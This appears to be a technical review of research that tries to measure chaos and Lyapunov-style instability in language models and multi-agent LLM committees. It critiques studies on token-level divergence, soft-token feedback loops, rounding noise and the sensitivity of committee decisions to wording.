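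The missing exponent may matter less than it seems, because some fields do without one. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) explains that the definition takes two limits, and the starting distance must go to zero first. For text, that step leaves only identical runs. For the atmosphere, the limits exist in principle, but the resulting exponent reflects the fastest and smallest eddies. No conceivable weather model will resolve those, so the paper calls reasoning based on the exponent irrelevant to forecasting. Forecasting depends instead on how errors of realistic size grow.

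Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues introduced the finite-size exponent for this purpose in *Predictability in the large*. In turbulence, when errors are larger than the smallest eddies but small compared with the largest, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the error's size, so an error ten times as large grows at a hundredth of the rate.

The difference can be large in simple systems too. *Predictability*, a review of the subject, describes a regular system weakly coupled to a chaotic one. An investment agent could work this way if it raised the share of its portfolio in stocks each day by 0.001 times a signal that follows the logistic map. Two runs that start with the same share need at least 100 days to get 0.1 apart, because their signals never differ by more than 1. But the combined system has an exponent of 0.69 per day, and at that rate a difference of a millionth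 would grow to 0.1 in about 17 days. Similarly, two runs of a coding agent may differ in wording within a single message but keep choosing the same files for much longer.

The best argument for measuring growth rates in agents despite the failed conditions is that a growth rate is well defined once the analyst states how the runs differ at the start, how to measure the distance between them and over what period. Shimao and colleagues specify all three. They start from 20 versions of a case: the original, ten rewordings and nine changes of format. They average the distance between the committees' preferences over all pairs and fit a line to the logarithm of that average from round 3 to round 20. None of this requires infinitesimal edits, close returns or an attractor of known dimension.

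However, the result is then no longer a property of the agent alone. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* points out that when the initial error isn't very small, the ordinary exponent may play no role, and its simple formula for the prediction horizon no longer holds. A rate measured between reworded prompts over 17 rounds therefore can't be used to predict the effect of a smaller edit, or what would happen by round 100. Comparing another committee with the one measured would require the same edits, preference scores and rounds.

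## What do experiments with full access to the model show?

Researchers who have a model's weights can change its internal numbers by tiny amounts, record its internal state at every token and calculate its derivatives. They can also control the order of the arithmetic, so that repeating a run gives exactly the same result. If they still can't get a stable exponent for generated text, limited access is not the only obstacle to estimating one for commercial agents.

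### Runs that agree and then jump apart

Jaca and colleagues compared pairs of runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open-weight reasoning model, under greedy decoding. The model first converts each prompt token into a list of numbers, its input embedding. In one run of each pair, they added a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to these numbers. They then measured how far apart the two runs' hidden states were at each later token.

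About 90% of the pairs behaved the same way. At first both runs produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank, so the exponent over this stretch was negative. Then the hidden difference changed which token scored highest. From that point the two contexts differed by a whole token, and the distance rose in large jumps until it saturated. The exponent over this second stretch was positive.

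An exponential curve generally fits such a record poorly. Suppose the distance is 0.001 until a different token raises it to 0.3. The average growth rate up to the jump is 0.057 per token if the jump happens at token 100, and 0.29 if it happens at token 20. The fitted "exponent" therefore reflects only when the jump occurred.

Jaca and colleagues therefore also use the first-divergence time, which is the number of generated tokens until two runs first select different tokens. They treat its distribution over many pairs as the counterpart of a Lyapunov time, with shorter times indicating more chaos. The first-divergence time needs no distance measure or fitting window, which makes it a clear improvement on the fitted exponent.

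The comparison with a Lyapunov time holds only if the hidden difference grows exponentially before the first different token. The difference could instead stay the same size and flip the first token whose lead over the runner-up is narrow enough. If one token in 200 has such a narrow lead, half of the pairs would diverge within about 138 tokens.

Shrinking the initial change would tell these two cases apart. If the difference grows at 0.05 per token, halving the initial change delays divergence by about 14 tokens. If the difference stays constant, halving the initial change roughly halves the share of tokens it can flip, so the median rises from 138 tokens to about 277. Jaca and colleagues don't report this comparison. They chose changes large enough to stand out from the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic but too small to flip the first token, which left only a narrow range. The sizes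 they used differ by only a factor of two.

Within a single pass through the network, small differences behaved as the theory assumes. The difference in the middle layers was proportional to the initial change, with a fitted power of 0.993 ± 0.007. The theory's smooth description no longer holds when the model picks one token.

Another experiment limited how many recent tokens the model's attention could reach. Attention is the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

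| Attention window | What happened to the pairs |
|---|---|
| One token | Never diverged, because nothing could carry the difference forward |
| Very small | Diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | Never diverged |
| Large | Diverged consistently, after a delay |

In the intermediate case, both runs generated identical tokens until these filled the window and the model could no longer access the altered prompt. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the difference forward. The result also suggests that the runs diverge only while the altered prompt can still influence them. If so, the change is more like the investment agent's altered target than a single push. However, the change had a length of 0.0001, below the range Jaca and colleagues had chosen to avoid rounding errors, so repeating the experiment with a larger change would be useful.

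### Near-ties between tokens

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai show where such jumps begin by nudging the internal state of a committee of five agents and measuring the margin, the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens. The nudges changed the text when the margin was narrow but not when it was wide.

They also calculated the derivative of the margin, which gives the direction in which a nudge narrows the margin fastest. Nudges in that direction changed the text within ten tokens in 43% of 360 trials, compared with 2.5% for nudges of the same size in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that calculus predicts a difference of this kind, but the test confirms that it persists through the full computation and the text that follows.

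The overall rate at narrow margins, 604 of 5,120 trials, combines eight sizes of nudge, including zero. Their published counts allow a breakdown:

| Size of nudge, relative to the internal state | Trials in which the text changed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 334 of 640 (52%) |
| 30% | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| 0.1% to 10% | 142 of 3,200 (4%) |
| None | 0 of 640 |

The overall rate depends on which nudge sizes were chosen, so the 604 doesn't measure how unstable the committee is. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai describe the nudges as stress tests and don't claim that real hardware errors would be this large. The contrast between narrow and wide margins is more dependable, because it held for words that carry content (10.8% against none), for five other policy questions (14.9% against 0.16%) and for a smaller model (17.2% against none).

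They then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered texts until the end of its 20 rounds. The wording stayed different in all 15. The committee's preferences or decision changed at some point in four cases, and its final decision was different in three. Three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often a nudge changes a decision, because they selected cases in which the text had already changed. But the results do show that the wording can diverge when the preferences and decisions don't. In the other 11 cases, two runs would separate on a divergence curve computed from the wording but not on one computed from the preferences.

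This method tests whether a nudge of a stated size changes the text soon after a particular token. It doesn't give a growth rate, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai don't claim that the committee is chaotic in the long-run sense.

### A loop without token choices

Jones removed the token choice altogether. His soft-token loop works as follows for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model he studied most closely:

1. The model receives a fixed prompt followed by a single vector of 896 numbers.
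2. It computes a probability for each of the 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary.
3. The program averages the embeddings of all these tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
4. This average replaces the vector from step 1, after the same prompt, and the cycle repeats.

Unlike ordinary generation, the loop has a state of fixed size that changes smoothly and can return close to an earlier value. Soft Thinking, a recent reasoning method, also feeds averaged embeddings back into the model, but its context grows. Jones doesn't claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic in the sense he studies.

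Because the loop is smooth, its derivative has an explicit formula. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, one step multiplies a small difference by

(1/T) · Σ · J

T is the temperature, and J is the derivative of the network's final hidden state with respect to the vector it received. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings, which measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens with different embeddings.

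The formula shows why near-ties matter here too. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, Σ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an exact tie and 0.0099 when one token has 99% of the probability. With everything else equal, the tie amplifies a small difference about 25 times as much as the 99% case does. In ordinary greedy decoding, a small difference at the same tie can change which token is chosen.

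A high temperature makes 1/T small, while a low one usually concentrates the probability on a single token, which makes Σ shrink faster than 1/T grows. Accordingly, in four long series of runs at different temperatures, Jones found chaos at intermediate settings, between about 0.6 and 1.9, mixed with settings at which the loop became periodic. He could also change the behaviour by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's internal state, but 11 of the 14 models he tested on regular grids of temperatures became chaotic through temperature alone. These figures exclude one model with a different architecture.

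### Do the loop's exponents hold up?

Jones measured exponents with the paired-run method described earlier. For each combination of temperature and steering strength, he discarded the first 300 steps and followed a pair of runs, offset by 10⁻⁶, over the next 300. He labelled the loop chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the state didn't repeat with any period up to 32 steps. In his narrower scan, 30% of 262,144 combinations met both conditions.

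For 448 combinations, he compared the exponents from paired runs with exponents calculated from the network's exact derivatives, and the two agreed to within 0.0041. A program that shared none of his code also reproduced the chaos, with exponents of 0.098 and 0.354 where the scan had found 0.113 and 0.359. Paired runs therefore measure a model-based system's exponent accurately when the system meets the conditions.

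Labels based on a few hundred steps were less dependable over longer runs:

| Check | Chaotic labels that held |
|---|---|
| 2,000 measured steps, narrower scan | 86 of 96 |
| 2,000 measured steps, wider scan | 92 of 96 |
| 100,000 steps, narrower scan | 143 of 192 |
| 100,000 steps, wider scan | 176 of 192 |
| Near the end of a period-doubling cascade | 135 of 235 |

In a period-doubling cascade, small changes to a setting turn a loop of period 3 into one of period 6, then 12, then 24. The doublings get closer together as the setting approaches a limit, called the accumulation point, beyond which chaos appears. At the accumulation point, a little over half of the labels held up. Labels of periodic behaviour were much more reliable, and all 192 that Jones checked held up.

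Most of the failures were long transients. In the 100,000-step check, the loops that lost their label had moved irregularly for between 600 and 97,500 steps before settling into a periodic cycle. Their long-run exponents are therefore not positive, even though a measurement over the first few hundred steps was correct for those steps. For an agent that stops after 200 messages, the early rate would be more useful than the long-run exponent, but it is not a permanent property of the system.

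Even where the label held, the exponent measured over 300 steps typically differed from the one measured over 2,000 steps by 0.02 to 0.03, and in the worst case by 0.30. If the true exponent is 0.10, an error of 0.03 makes the prediction horizon either 43% too long or 23% too short.

### One model, many exponents

The result also depends on where the loop starts. At one setting of temperature and steering, Jones's usual starting vector led to chaos, with an exponent of 0.095, while another led the same model to repeat "is it" indefinitely, with an exponent of −1.29. At a nearby setting, he proved that two different stable cycles coexist, using arithmetic that strictly bounds every rounding error.

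Prompts matter as much. Jones mapped the same range of temperatures and steering strengths with 19 prompts, including reworded and shuffled instructions. Every prompt produced chaos, but at different settings. At least one prompt produced chaos at 48% of the settings, but only 3% of the settings were chaotic for half of the prompts or more.

So even in this clean system, the exponent depends on the prompt, temperature and starting point as well as the model. An exponent measured on one task would be a poor guide to another, even if the provider published all the model's weights.

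Letting the loop use more of its past made chaos more common. A model with 7 billion parameters was chaotic at one in three of the temperatures tested when it received only its latest averaged embedding, and at more than four in five when it received the last 8 or 16. The one-vector loop therefore may not overstate the sensitivity of systems with long contexts.

### Rounding errors as a natural experiment

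Jones ran each of the 448 combinations twice from exactly the same start, changing only which other runs the hardware processed at the same time. This change in batching caused rounding differences between the two runs.

With 64-bit numbers, the pair moved more than 1% apart in 190 of the 192 chaotic loops, close to the step that the loop's exponent implied. In 182 of the 192 periodic loops, the pair stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. By the last 500 steps, the most probable tokens differed in 173 of the chaotic pairs and seven of the periodic ones. When Jones kept the layout fixed, every pair matched to the last bit.

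Here the exponent indicates when a tiny discrepancy will become visible, which is what an operator would want to know. This works because a discrepancy in 64-bit arithmetic can start small enough to grow for many steps before it is visible. A relative error of 10⁻¹⁶ that grows at an exponential rate of 0.3 per step takes about 107 steps to reach 1%.

Language models usually run with far fewer digits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a single rounding can change a number by about 0.4%, and an error of that size would grow to 1% in three steps at the same rate. Jones found that with bfloat16 almost all pairs separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. Even someone with the weights could then no longer read the loop's exponent from the divergence curve.

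Diverging runs may still reach the same answer. Jones gave 256 school mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-7B in batches of 16 and then of 8. Changing the batch size changed 21% of the answers from Soft Thinking but only 2.3% of those from ordinary greedy reasoning. Soft Thinking also made this model answer most of the problems wrongly, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the feedback method alone. In three dedicated reasoning models, nearly all the changes occurred on problems where a run reached its length limit. When both runs finished within their limits, 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed, and none of 477 answers from ordinary sampled reasoning did.

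### Rounding within a single pass

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, look at rounding on a smaller scale, within the computation of one token. They shift the input embedding x by a distance ε in a direction v and compute

D(ε, v) = |f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε

where f is the final hidden state. If the computation were exact, D would settle at a fixed value as ε became small. In real arithmetic, they find three regimes:

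- When ε is large enough, D follows the network's true derivatives and depends on the direction.
- When ε is smaller, rounding errors dominate. D becomes very large and hardly depends on the direction.
- When ε is smaller still, the shift disappears in rounding and the output doesn't change at all.

Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic, which is misleading because no rule is applied repeatedly over time and D isn't a growth rate. D becomes large there mainly because the calculation divides a rounding error by ε, which is very small. If rounding moves the output by 0.0001, D is 1,000 for an ε of 10⁻⁷ and a million for 10⁻¹⁰. Jones's paired runs produce the same kind of error when their offset falls below the noise.

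In Llama-3.1-8B, the median change between neighbouring tiny steps was exactly zero, while the average slope was in the millions, because the output stays flat over long stretches and occasionally jumps. Near an artificially created tie between two tokens, about 16% of adjacent points on a fine grid had different winning tokens, so the choice of token can depend on the last digits of the arithmetic.

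Averaging removes much of this error. In one direction, the true derivative was 615. A single measurement gave more than 900, but averaging ten passes with a little added noise gave about 600. So this error comes from the measurement and the number format, and anyone with access to the model's internals can reduce it.

Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains the 23% to 31% failure rates that other researchers reported for multi-agent systems. They did not test any multi-agent systems, so this is a conjecture.

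### Exponents across layers

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" that uses the network's layers as its time steps:

λ = (1/(n − m)) · ln( |δₙ| / |δₘ| ), as δₘ → 0

Here δₘ is a small change to the state after layer m, and δₙ is the difference it causes after layer n. The formula measures how a change grows while the model computes one token, not whether two texts separate as generation continues. Each layer also applies a different rule, and the model tested has only 40 layers, so no long-run average exists.

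Their evidence is also thin. While the model processed the sentence "Cats are animals", they changed one internal number at each of four depths and compared the resulting change in each number of the next layer's output with the original change. Shallow layers mostly appeared to shrink the change, and deep layers to enlarge it. But comparing single numbers can hide growth. If each of the state's 5,120 numbers per token moves by a tenth of the original change, this method classifies them all as converging, although the whole change, as a vector, is about seven times as long as the original.

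Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5% of the internal values to zero in every layer, which lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions. However, deleting values in all 40 layers damages the computation repeatedly, and a stable system could also lose accuracy that way. They define another version of the exponent that uses generated tokens as time steps, which would be relevant to agents, but they report no measurements of it.

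Jaca and colleagues calculated the maximum factor by which individual parts of the network can stretch a small difference. It was above 1 at essentially every layer, both for attention and for the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They think this stretching helps cause chaos and that the normalization steps, which rescale the state, counteract it.

However, strong stretching in single steps is weak evidence of instability. Jones describes a stable cycle of eight steps in which every step stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21. Over the complete cycle, all small differences shrink, because later steps compress what earlier steps stretch. In one of his scans, the average logarithm of the maximum stretching was positive at every setting, with a median of 2.98 for chaotic loops and 2.57 for periodic ones. In a sample of 24 settings, he had to multiply the derivatives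 over about 20 successive steps to tell reliably which loops were chaotic.

In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) study models that apply the same attention layer repeatedly. The rule doesn't change between repetitions, so an exponent across them makes sense. They find that the best-performing models have a largest exponent close to zero, and that normalization lowers the exponent. The exponent describes how a model's internal state develops while it works on one input, and it doesn't predict how generated text will behave.

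### Which obstacles does access remove?

Some failures do come from a lack of access. The loop described earlier produced repeating text while its state was chaotic, and other loops did the same. Jones found 182 chaotic loops along one series of 1,400 temperature settings, and in 65 of them the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for all 2,000 steps. With full access, researchers can detect such cases. They can also compute derivatives, start runs very close together and repeat runs exactly, which was enough to measure exponents well in the soft-token loop.

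Full access to the model was not enough to estimate a stability exponent in ordinary generation. Jaca and colleagues had greedy decoding, complete hidden states and control over the input embeddings, and they still found long agreement between runs followed by jumps. Publishing the weights would not remove the jumps, because they come from picking one token at a time. It also would not change the fact that the altered prompt remains in the context and the outcome depends on the prompt and the starting point.

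The number format is a separate limit, which researchers could still reduce. The paired runs by Jaca and colleagues used one small model with 16-bit arithmetic. With 64-bit arithmetic, researchers could start with much smaller differences and see whether the hidden difference grows steadily before the first different token. If it does, that early phase may have a meaningful growth rate. The phase would end at the first different token, which is also when someone reading only the text could first notice that the runs had separated.

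## What have studies of black-box agents measured?

Two runs of an agent usually produce different text early. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), runs of an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview started identically but typically first differed at token 5 at temperature 1, and at token 56 at temperature 0. Studies of black-box agents therefore mostly measure later differences, such as how far the runs diverge in their preferences, topics or decisions.

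### A committee's preferences

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compute an exponent from agents' outputs. Five agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent writes an argument of at most 110 words and gives the options preference weights that sum to 1. Each agent sees the last 15 arguments, from three rounds, and a table of everyone's latest preferences. At the end, the agents vote privately and the majority decides.

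The researchers average the five agents' preferences in each round and aim for 20 runs per condition. They fit a line to the logarithm of the average distance between runs from round 3 to round 20, as in their experiment with 20 versions of a case. They call the line's slope an empirical Lyapunov exponent and compute it for 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance.

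The experiment with 20 versions, from *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, was deterministic, so any separation between its runs must come from the changes in wording and format.

The other experiment repeats the same prompt on commercial models, so the differences come from the providers' servers. When GPT-4.1-mini received one prompt 20 times at temperature 0, the text and the stated preferences varied in roughly 40–50% of trials. A full run contains 100 agent messages, and each can add a new discrepancy. The reruns therefore measure how runs separate under independent noise, not how one small initial difference grows.

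For HL-01, a scenario about choosing a national health system, the commercial models gave these slopes at temperature 0:

| Committee | Without roles | With roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in all five seats | 0.0221 | 0.0541 |
| Models from four companies | 0.0947 | 0.0519 |

The roles were a chair, who was told to synthesize the discussion, and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. Shimao and colleagues conclude that assigning roles and mixing models each make a committee less stable, but the effect of doing both isn't the sum of the two separate effects.

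Shortening the agents' memory from 15 visible arguments to 3 lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, and shortening it to 1 lowered the slope in both scenarios tested. The researchers take this as evidence that agents amplify differences by responding to recent arguments. That is plausible, but if shorter memory had no effect, all four slopes would fall by chance about one time in 16. The agents also kept the table of preferences, so some feedback remained even with one argument.

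The researchers don't claim that all such committees are chaotic, and they ask readers to treat the slope as an "annealed instability index". "Annealed" here means that they average the distances before taking the logarithm, whereas an exponent averages the logarithms.

This order matters when runs behave differently from one another. Suppose 20 runs start 0.01 apart, and 19 stay that close while one ends at a distance of 1 from the others. That run is in a tenth of the pairs (19 of 190). The logarithm of the average distance rises by 2.4, but the average of the logarithms rises by only 0.46. Over 17 rounds, a rise of 2.4 is 0.14 per round, more than any slope in the table, so one diverging run can make a committee design look unstable.

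### Slow growth mistaken for exponential growth

Despite these limits, the paper states that a positive slope "indicates exponential divergence of trajectories". But a line fitted to the logarithm of any growing distance has a positive slope, even if the growth is not exponential.

The growth is also small. Slopes of 0.0221, 0.0541 and 0.0947 mean that the distance grows by factors of about 1.5, 2.5 and 5 between round 3 and round 20. Many kinds of growth look alike over such a short range, as the same fit shows when applied to four processes without chaos. The slopes below are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper, and assume a distance of zero at round 0.

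| Process | Fitted slope, rounds 3–20 |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks by 8% each round while independent noise adds to it | 0.022 |
| Each run follows its own random walk, so the distance grows as √t | 0.051 |
| Each round, the runs move 10% of the remaining way towards different end points | 0.059 |
| Each run moves steadily in its own direction, so the distance grows as t | 0.102 |

The noisy system in the top row has a true exponent of about −0.08, yet its slope matches that of the GPT-4.1-mini committee without roles. A random walk has an exponent of zero, and its slope is close to those of both committees with roles. The mixed committee without roles has a slope of 0.0947, slightly below that of steady linear growth. Two runs that each move 1.5% of the remaining distance to different end points every round would give a slope of about 0.094.

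The slope alone therefore can't show that a committee's runs separate exponentially, even in the deterministic experiment, which has no noise. Each committee in that experiment keeps its own version of the case in its prompt for all 20 rounds, so an obvious explanation for the slope is that the runs have different end points.

The shape of the curve would provide more evidence. With exponential growth at 0.0541 per round, the distance grows by a factor of 1.54 both from round 3 to round 11 and from round 12 to round 20. With a random walk, it grows by a factor of 1.91 over the first stretch and 1.29 over the second. An analyst could compare the two stretches and resample the runs to see how uncertain the difference is.

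Shimao and colleagues report two further tests, but neither settles the question. In one, they shuffled the order of the rounds within each run 2,000 times and recomputed the slope. For the immigration scenario IM-01, the observed slope was far above the slopes from the shuffled data. This shows that there is some trend, but a random walk would also pass this test given enough runs.

The other test restarted the discussion 30 times from the same point at temperature 0.7, then subtracted the initial distance between the continuations from their average distance later on. The result was positive for all five starting points. But continuations of one state start at distance zero, so the result is positive whenever they differ at all. It confirms that sampled runs separate, which was already clear, but doesn't measure how they separate.

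The paper also calls the committee a "chaos amplifier" that turns tiny server discrepancies into different outcomes, but the measured slopes are too small to explain this effect. For IM-01 with roles, the slope was 0.0838. At that rate, a difference grows about fivefold over 20 rounds, so a rounding error of 0.4% would reach only about 2%. Yet in 9 of 20 runs the committee chose an option other than the most common one. Most of the amplification must therefore happen in some other way, such as a changed token that alters an argument early on or a sudden switch from one option to another.

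### A linear account of committee discussions

Some real discussions do resemble the stable processes in the table. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. The agents formed a ring, and each saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. The experiment ran each of ten cases three times with each of three models, for 90 runs. Each run had five rounds after the initial answers.

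They fitted a linear rule in which each agent moves partway towards its neighbour's probabilities and partway towards a fixed set of its own, called its anchor:

new opinion = old opinion + α · (neighbour − old opinion) + β · (anchor − old opinion)

The average β was between 0.34 and 0.36 for all three models. If every agent had a β of 0.34 and a moderate α, the largest exponent would be ln(1 − 0.34), or about −0.42. Two runs with the same anchors would converge quickly, while runs with different anchors would settle at different points.

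Pokharel and Dantu tested the rule on runs they had not used to fit it. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 44% of the variation in the round-to-round changes, compared with about 5% for rules without a hidden anchor. For Qwen3-32B, it explained only 8%, slightly less than the simpler rules. For gpt-oss-20b, its predictions were less accurate than always predicting the average change.

So a stable rule can describe part of one model's behaviour, in a task and committee different from those of Shimao and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the discussions are stable, because a straight line fitted to successive values of the chaotic logistic map has a slope of zero, which would also suggest strong stability. But the stable rule is a rival explanation that has been tested on held-out runs, and the claim of exponential divergence still lacks such a test.

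### Which comparisons hold up?

Like the gait exponent, the slope could still be useful for comparing designs if the differences between them are larger than the measurement's scatter. The text gives the four HL-01 slopes without error bars, but another experiment in the paper gives a rough estimate of the scatter.

For IM-01, the researchers repeated the measurement at eight temperatures, with 20 runs at each. With roles, the slope was 0.0838 at temperature 0, 0.0879 at 0.00001 and 0.0400 at 0.0001. These temperatures are practically the same, so most of the difference between 0.0879 and 0.0400 is probably scatter. The paper describes the slope as statistically flat across all eight temperatures. If we treat the slopes at different temperatures as repeated measurements, the standard deviation of a single slope is about 0.018 with roles and 0.010 without.

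If HL-01 has similar scatter, its increase from 0.0221 to 0.0541 is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The drop from 0.0947 to 0.0519 when mixed committees receive roles is about 1.7 standard errors, if mixed committees vary as much as the others with roles. The claim that the two effects aren't additive depends on this drop, so it needs repeated measurements.

For IM-01 itself, the evidence that roles matter is much stronger. All eight slopes with roles (0.0400 or higher) were above all eight without (0.0317 or lower). Roles also raised the slope for each of five models, at both temperature 0 and 0.1.

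The other scenarios are less consistent. Committees of GPT-4.1-mini had a higher slope with roles than without them in only six of the 12 scenarios at temperature 0, and in eight at temperature 0.1. Where roles are concerned, the paper's table only weakly supports its claim that uniform committees without roles are "generally" the least divergent. Roles seem to destabilize the discussion of only some questions.

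The evidence for a special role is stronger for the chair. In IM-01, the chair changed its preferred option 2.76 times per run on average, while each of the other agents changed less than once. Removing the chair's instructions lowered the slope from 0.0838 to 0.0304, and all 20 runs then reached the same decision. However, the median time to a majority rose from 2 rounds to 16, a delay that the slope does not show.

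Removing these instructions lowered the slope in all five scenarios tested, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only two. Shimao and colleagues reasonably call the effect scenario-dependent.

The slope is also a poor guide to how often decisions change. Without the chair's instructions, the slope was 0.0304 and no decisions changed. In a test of six wordings of IM-01, the slope was 0.0300, but two wordings led to a different option from the other four.

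A slope doesn't measure how far apart the runs already are. If one committee's runs move from 0.60 to 0.66 apart and another's move from 0.01 to 0.05, the slopes between those end points are 0.006 and 0.095. The second committee looks far less stable, although one of its runs predicts the next much better.

### What rewording shows

The test with six wordings illustrates why the two experiments need to stay separate. Shimao and colleagues wrote the immigration scenario in styles including formal, conversational and legal. GPT-4o rated every pair of versions at least 8.5 out of 10 for preserving meaning. A committee of GPT-4.1-mini agents with roles then processed each version once.

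The resulting slope was 0.030, well below the 0.0838 for identical prompts. The researchers infer that changes in wording disturb the system less than server noise does. This is hard to believe, since rounding differences on the server are normally tiny and a new wording changes much of the text. Different wordings may instead push the runs apart before round 3, which would leave less room for the gap to grow afterwards.

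The split in decisions is also uninformative here. Identical prompts led to a minority decision in 45% of runs, so two out of six is about what one would expect if wording had no effect. The paper calls the split directional rather than definitive.

In the deterministic experiment, reworded cases often led to different recommendations, which server noise can't explain. This finding doesn't depend on estimating an exponent, choosing a fitting window or assuming exponential growth. It is the most useful result of this research for anyone who relies on a committee's advice.

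It is less clear that the committee causes the sensitivity, since a single agent might be just as sensitive to wording. In their later work on near-ties between tokens, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they have not compared the committee with a single agent or with agents that don't share their messages, and they recommend doing so in future work.

### Spread among repeated loops

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, also computes an exponent-like quantity from outputs. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini continues a text for 30 steps, and each output joins the context for the next step. Several runs start from the same text but have independent random sampling. Kaplanski turns recent text from each run into a sentence embedding, finds the directions in which the runs differ most, and computes

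λₖ = (1/2n) · ln( μₖ(end) / μₖ(start) )

Here μₖ is the variance between runs along the k-th direction and n is the number of steps. The factor ½ converts growth in variance into growth in distance.

Kaplanski calls the quantity "Lyapunov-like" because sampled text has no smooth derivative, and uses it only to compare types of loop. The study has only three runs per starting text, which give at most two exponents.

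Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the variance. Suppose the runs differ along a single direction, the differences are normally distributed, the true variance never changes, and the two variance estimates are independent. Over a window of 14 steps, the exponent estimated from one starting text would then have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a value of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. Averaging over many starting texts reduces this variation.

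In his main experiment, Kaplanski inserts a passage at step 15 and checks whether the loop ends in a different cluster of embeddings from an undisturbed run, a test that doesn't require an exponent. With a 400-token passage written to fit the conversation, 67% of loops ended in a different cluster. But two undisturbed runs of the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so the passage added only about 32 percentage points.

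The result also depended on the loop's memory. When the program kept only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of loops left their original cluster after the 400-token passage and were still outside it at the end. With the full history, the share was about half, and it rose to 75–80% when the passage was 1,500 tokens long. With the 12,000-character limit, the passage dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, and the loop tended to return to its usual topics. The same model can therefore look resistant or easily diverted depending on how the program handles memory. This fits the committee result, where a shorter memory lowered the slope.

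The program had an even stronger effect when each output replaced the previous context. Almost every inserted passage then seemed to divert the loop, because the passage itself became the next state. When the model received the passage but the program didn't store it as the next state, only 12–32% of loops changed cluster.

The result also depends on how the clusters are chosen. With limited memory and a 400-token passage, the share of loops that moved to a new cluster and ended in that same cluster was 10% with four clusters, 16% with twelve, and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters from the data. Kaplanski reports all three figures and concludes only that the share stayed below half.

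### A prediction fixed in advance

A curve with the expected shape is evidence of instability only if it also rises above the noise. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) is a good example because Cochinescu fixed his prediction before generating any text. His program adds a small hidden state, representing style and topics, to an unchanged language model. The program uses this state to choose among several candidate replies, and the state shifts with the material the program selects.

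The test compares "twins", two copies that start in the same state. In some pairs the twins receive different histories, while in others they receive the same history and differ only through independent noise, which gives a noise floor. Cochinescu simulated the hidden state without the language model and recorded four predicted features of the curve. He also stored a digital fingerprint of the prediction file so any later change would be detectable.

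With a small Qwen model and 24 turns, the average curve levelled off as predicted. But the separation attributable to different histories was only 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.019. Cochinescu therefore concludes that the curve's matching shape isn't evidence of an effect of history. An analyst who had no noise floor to compare it with could have reported the same curve as a success.

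Unlike in a normal conversation, the language model in this setup never sees earlier turns, and only the added program has a memory. The result therefore doesn't show that conversation histories have no effect on agents in general.

### The geometry of a single loop

The loops studied by Tacheny don't provide an exponent, but they raise the question of what counts as stable. Each loop applies one instruction to its own output again and again. Tacheny adjusts the similarity scores between embeddings to match human judgments, then looks for clusters, which are stretches of a run that meet three conditions:

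- Each output is similar enough to the one before.
- No output is too far from the cluster's centre.
- Violations don't continue for more than a set number of steps.

Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it settles in one cluster and exploratory if it never settles. Repeatedly paraphrasing a sentence was contractive, and repeatedly negating it was exploratory. Neither instruction made the loop cycle among clusters. Both loops used the same model, so Tacheny attributes the difference to the instruction. This result is useful for designing loops, and it is another reason not to treat stability as a property of the model alone.

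A loop can be "contractive" in this sense without having a negative exponent. Suppose a loop rewrites a paragraph that contains one number, and the number follows the logistic map while the rest of the text stays nearly the same. All the outputs could lie in one tight cluster, so the loop would count as contractive, but two runs whose numbers start almost equal would soon have unrelated ones. Conversely, two runs of an exploratory loop could move through many topics and stay close together throughout.

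### An instability signal from token probabilities

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* also works with single runs, but uses them to predict wrong answers. At each token, the method takes the model's 50 most probable options and computes

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread widely across the options. Dₜ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the probabilities changed since the previous token. It is zero if they stayed the same and ln 2, about 0.69, if the two sets of options don't overlap. A run's instability strength is its highest value of Iₜ. The paper's full formula multiplies Hₜ by a weight λ, which is fixed at 1 and is not a Lyapunov exponent.

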